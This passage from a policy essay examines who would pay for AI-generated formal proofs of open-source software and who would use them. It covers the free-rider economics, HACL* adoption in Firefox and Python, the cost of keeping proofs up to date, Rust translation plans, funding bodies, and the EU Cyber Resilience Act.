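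Open-weight models could make maintainers less dependent on frontier companies for the upkeep of proofs. Adjusting a proof after a small change should usually be easier than writing the first one, and the checker applies the same test to a proof from a cheap model as to one from an expensive model. A frontier company might write the original proof, and the maintainers could keep it current with a model they run themselves. Nobody has shown that this works on a large library, but testing it would be inexpensive because the proofs and the models are already public.

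The main options differ as follows:

| Option | Speed for defenders | Misuse risk | Spread of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government clearances and a first look | Slow for anyone without clearance | Low from criminals, but the state may keep flaws for its own use | Very narrow |
| A list of chosen partners | Fast for partners, slow for others | Low until rivals release similar models | Narrow, and the company or its government can end it |
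| Access for verified users | Days to weeks | Moderate, since criminals may steal or resell accounts | Wider, but still revocable |
| Closed model, published patches and proofs | Fast for the software the company chooses | Low for proofs, higher for patches | Anyone can check and keep the results, but the company sets the priorities |
| Open weights after a head start | Months later for those without early access | High where patching is slow | Wide and permanent, though few can train the next model |

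A company could combine these options by giving verified defenders early access and publishing proofs as it completes them. This looks better than any single option because it would protect people who never qualified for access, while giving attackers little that they couldn't soon get from an open-weight model. To address the concentration objection, the company would also have to give up some control over priorities, for instance by reserving a fixed share of its computing power for programs and properties that an independent body of maintainers selects. Otherwise, a neglected library could stay unprotected because nobody at the company thought of it.

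## Who would pay for secure open systems, and who would use them?

A neglected library can have thousands of users, none of whom would gain enough from a security proof to pay for it alone. Suppose a proof costs $1 million, and 10,000 companies that use the library would each save $1,500 by avoiding breaches and emergency repairs. Together they would save $15 million, but a company that paid for the whole proof would lose $998,500.

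If all the companies shared the cost, each would pay $100, and contributing would still be worthwhile if only 667 joined. But each company would do better by letting the others pay, because an open-source licence lets everyone use the verified version. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and astrangeattractor points out that cheaper proofs only partly solve it. If AI cut the cost to $100,000, 67 companies would be enough, but somebody would still have to organise them. The cost would have to fall below $1,500 before any of these companies would pay for the whole proof alone.

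One large user can be enough to fund a proof. A cloud company that would save $3 million from the proof has good reason to pay for it, and the other users then get it free. This helps libraries that large companies depend on heavily, but it does little for software whose users are all small.

The maintainers are worse off than any of the users, because they have to review the proof and keep it up to date but receive none of the $15 million. *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that almost half of the most important open-source software depends on one or two people who earn little for the work.

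### Why Firefox adopted verified code

People may not use verified software even when somebody else has paid for it. miTLS is a verified implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. Researchers developed it over ten years, but far more programs use OpenSSL, which is not verified. astrangeattractor finds that the verified kernel seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert are also still used mostly in a few safety-critical products.

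HACL*, the verified cryptographic library, has spread much further than miTLS. Firefox began using some of its code in 2017, through Mozilla's encryption library, NSS. *Formal verification of open source software* (Böck, 2019) lists this among the field's successes. The Linux kernel later adopted HACL* code too, and since 2025 HACL* has supplied all the hash functions that Python includes by default. HACL* and miTLS were part of the same research effort, Project Everest, so a difference in skill or funding is unlikely to explain why HACL* spread and miTLS didn't.

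The most obvious difference is how much the user has to change. miTLS provides a different set of functions from OpenSSL, so programmers would have to rewrite their applications to use it. HACL* could replace functions inside NSS one at a time, leaving the rest of Firefox unchanged. Adopting seL4 takes even more work than adopting miTLS, because a kernel is no use without drivers, file systems and applications that work with it.

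Speed mattered as well. The first HACL* code in Firefox ran faster than the code it replaced, whereas CompCert can produce slower programs than other compilers, which use optimisations that nobody has verified. Mozilla's engineers also wanted code they could read, and the style of HACL*'s machine-generated C was an obstacle until the researchers improved it. HACL*'s developers spent about two and a half years fitting their code to Python's interfaces and build system.

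These cases are too few to show which differences mattered most. HACL* also had the advantage that the definition of a hash function never changes, so its proof seldom needs repair. Other projects, such as web browsers and operating systems, cannot easily copy this advantage because they change every week.

Hansen (2026) argues in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language* that AI-written proofs will achieve little unless ordinary engineers know that provably correct code is possible and are comfortable enough with it to ask their AI tools for it. Hansen calls the hope that AI will remove this need "pure cope". The verified cryptography library HACL* is a partial counterexample, since millions of people use it without knowing it exists. Hansen is probably right about new applications, because someone has to decide what each one should do before an AI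 can prove that the code does it.

### Keeping a proof up to date

Software, unlike a mathematical theorem, has to change as conditions and needs change (*Open Proofs*, 2009), but a proof applies only to the version of the program it describes. Wheeler (2009), who devised the countermeasure to Thompson's compiler attack, therefore proposed "open proofs", in which the program, its proof and the tools that check the proof are all open source, so that other people can update them. He also hoped that working examples would break a vicious circle in which developers doubted that proof was practical because they had never seen it used.

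The effort needed to verify an update depends less on the size of the change than on how many other parts of the proof it affects. seL4's developers described two cases in 2009. A new request that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. A change to how programs reply to one another's messages affected less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke rules that the proof relied on throughout the kernel.

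Large research teams can keep proofs up to date as software changes. According to Microsoft's *Project Everest*, dozens of researchers and engineers worked on about 600,000 lines of code and proofs, which their systems rebuilt and checked hundreds of times a day. In Anthropic's study, the proof for a single program can be that long. A volunteer could not repair such a proof by hand, but an AI agent could write a new one for each release.

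That would make upkeep a computing expense. If the first proof cost $50,000 and each repair cost a tenth of that, a library with monthly releases would need $60,000 a year for repairs. Over five years, that would be six times the cost of the original proof. Verifying only two releases a year would reduce the annual cost to $10,000, but users of the other ten would have no current proof.

AI cannot take over every decision. When a proof fails after a change, the new code may be wrong, the proof may need a different argument, or the specification may describe behaviour that the developers no longer want. An AI agent can test the first two possibilities, but only the maintainers can decide whether the specification still describes what they want.

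### The cheaper rival: memory-safe languages

Many projects could get much of the benefit by using Rust, a fast programming language, instead of writing proofs. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory, and Rust programs check for the remaining errors as they run. Researchers have formally verified the rules behind this memory-safety guarantee, but not the compiler itself.

*The Great Refactor* (Bradley and Sastry, 2025) proposes using AI to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code into Rust before 2030. A new non-profit would do the work for about $100 million, or $1 a line. seL4's original proof would have cost about $500 a line at the salaries in the proposal's budget.

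Their budget sets aside only $5 million for AI services over five years, against about $70 million for staff, because they expect human review of the translations to be the bottleneck. Fifteen Rust engineers would validate the translated code. To cover 100 million lines in five years, each would have to check about 6,000 lines every working day. Nobody can review code carefully at that speed, so the plan depends on automatic tests that compare the old and new versions.

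Bradley and Sastry estimate savings of $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5 per cent of flaws, that each incident costs $4.8 million and that fixing a flaw costs $3,000. On those figures, each flaw avoided is worth about $27,000, so the project would break even by removing 3,700 memory errors, or one for every 27,000 lines. Google has estimated that Android's C and C++ code historically had about one per 1,000 lines. Mature libraries may have far fewer, but the project could fall far short of its target and still repay its cost if people install the new versions.

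The best evidence for memory-safe languages comes from Android. Memory errors fell from 76 per cent of its vulnerabilities to 24 per cent in six years, and in November 2025 Google reported that the share had dropped below 20 per cent. The number of memory errors also fell. Android's engineers achieved this mainly by writing new code in safe languages, while the flaws in the old code dwindled as people found and fixed them. This is a strong reason to write new code in Rust, but a weaker reason to translate old code, because translation can introduce new mistakes into code that has been tested by years of use.

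Rust's compiler does not check whether a program does what its users want. A bank's software can be memory-safe and still show one customer's account to another. Memory-safe programs can also crash. In November 2025 a Rust program at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, stopped when a configuration file grew larger than expected, and many of those sites were unavailable for hours. Programmers can also switch off some of the compiler's checks in sections they mark as unsafe.

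Proofs could rule out some of the errors that Rust doesn't prevent, and Bradley and Sastry see translation as a step towards such proofs. OpenNET reports that Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust, using Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. A project with little money would probably do best to write new code in a safe language first, then pay for proofs about the few parts where a logical error would do the most harm.

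### Who pays now

After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation persuaded large technology companies to pledge $3.9 million over three years to neglected projects, including OpenSSL. Its current fund, Alpha-Omega, started in 2022 with $5 million from Microsoft and Google. In March 2026 a group of companies that included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave another $12.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF to distribute. Most of this money pays for audits, security staff and repairs, with very little going to proofs.

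The Open Source Pledge, which the software company Sentry started, asks companies to give maintainers $2,000 a year for every developer they employ. RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026) reports that the pledge has raised $7.2 million in about two years, which equals one year's contribution for 3,600 developers, a tiny fraction of the world's total. Miricioiu, who works on the pledge, found that companies' willingness to pay was only part of the difficulty. When companies asked whom to pay, he could not always tell them, because programs often contain compiled pieces of other programs that are not on any list of components.

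Governments have paid for much of the research. Besides HACMS, DARPA has funded PROVERS, which aims to make proof tools usable by ordinary engineers and to reduce the work of repairing proofs. DARPA also runs TRACTOR, a programme to automate translation from C to Rust. In IT Brew's *DARPA wants automation to cut costs of rewriting legacy C code* (2024), TRACTOR's manager said that many companies no longer want to maintain their C code but cannot afford to pay people to rewrite it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI systems. Small grants matter too. NLnet's *Libre-SOC Formal Correctness Proofs* describes one that supported proofs about an open chip design from 2019 to 2022.

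Research grants usually end at about the time upkeep begins. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is unusual in paying to maintain existing open-source software, which is closer to what a verified library needs. The Great Refactor has an estimated twentyfold return, but it still lacked its $100 million in funding when daily.dev summarised the plan.

Theorem, the start-up that worked with Anthropic on its proofs, has offered open-source projects free help with verification. The offer makes commercial sense for now because it brings the start-up publicity and difficult test cases. But a project that accepts should find out who will pay for the next proof if the company changes its business or runs out of money. The project can protect itself by insisting on open tools and on a proof that another supplier's AI can update.

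### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers a stronger reason to pay by setting security rules for most software and connected devices sold in the European Union. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

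From that date a manufacturer must check the components it builds into a product, including open-source ones, and fix their flaws for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. If it writes a fix for an open-source component, it must share the fix with the maintainers, so companies can no longer free-ride by keeping such repairs to themselves.

The Act sets lighter rules for those who develop or support open-source software. It creates a category called the open-source steward, typically a foundation that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use.

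| Role | Main duties | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Secure design, checks on components, repairs during the support period, reports of exploited flaws | Up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Steward | A security policy, cooperation with authorities, reports of exploited flaws in software it helps develop | None |
| Volunteer who does not sell the software | None | None |

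Because stewards do not have a manufacturer's full obligations, they are not allowed to put the CE mark, the EU's label for compliant products, on the software they support, as OpenSSF notes in its guide for stewards. It is less clear when they must start reporting. The Linux Foundation's *How OSPOs Are Preparing Organizations for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* identifies Article 24 as the source of stewards' obligations. TechTarget lists stewards among those who must report from September 2026, but their duty to report comes from Article 24, which applies only from December 2027.

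The Act will do little for equipment already in use. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that a product sold before 11 December 2027 is generally exempt from the main rules unless the manufacturer substantially modifies it. The reporting duty covers older products, even after support ends, but only for flaws that the manufacturer knows about. Manufacturers do not have to search their old products for flaws, and those that don't will have fewer to report. Open-source organisations may not be ready in time. The Linux Foundation found gaps in their readiness in 2025 and expects its 2026 research to show the same gaps.

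The Act could create a market for mathematical proofs, although it doesn't require them. Suppose each of the 10,000 companies in the earlier example now spends $500 a year checking the same library. Together they spend $5 million a year repeating one another's work, which is five times the price of the proof. A public proof would replace only part of those checks, and each company would still prefer someone else to pay for it. But because every company now has to budget for the checks, a joint purchase is easier to justify than when the only benefit was avoiding a possible breach. The Act also allows the European Commission to set up voluntary security certification schemes for open-source software. A foundation could use such a scheme to collect money from the manufacturers that rely on its certificates.

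### Poorer countries and small public bodies

Copying software costs almost nothing, so a clinic in Malawi can use a verified library on the same terms as a bank in Frankfurt. Firefox and Python users around the world received HACL* through ordinary updates. Europe's rules may also improve devices sold elsewhere, because many manufacturers will find it cheaper to make one secure version for all markets than a separate one for Europe.

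Systems that no longer receive updates lose this benefit. Cheap phones often lose support within a few years, and people keep using them or resell them. Bradley and Sastry acknowledge that critical infrastructure often runs outdated software because its operators fear disrupting a system that works. A small water company may have nobody who could test a new version, even if the software is free. A service that a supplier hosts and updates would solve part of this problem, but it needs a reliable connection and an annual payment, and one breach at the supplier could affect all its customers.

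Better software would still leave much of the work of security undone. In 2022, for example, a criminal gang called Conti disrupted Costa Rica's finance ministry and other public bodies so badly that the president declared a national emergency. Investigators concluded that the gang first got in with stolen login details. Verified software might have limited how far the attackers could spread, but Costa Rica also needed stronger logins, tested backups and people to respond to the attack.

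Funders could choose which software to secure with poorer users in mind. Proposals such as the Great Refactor select libraries that matter to American infrastructure, and although other countries can use the results, they may depend on different software. More than 70 countries, most of them low- or middle-income, use DHIS2, an open-source system for health records and statistics that the University of Oslo coordinates. It is mainly written in Java, which already manages memory automatically, so translating it into Rust would add little security. Proving that each health worker can see only the records they are allowed to see would add much more. One proof could serve dozens of health ministries, if someone also paid to keep it up to date and to help each ministry install the updates.
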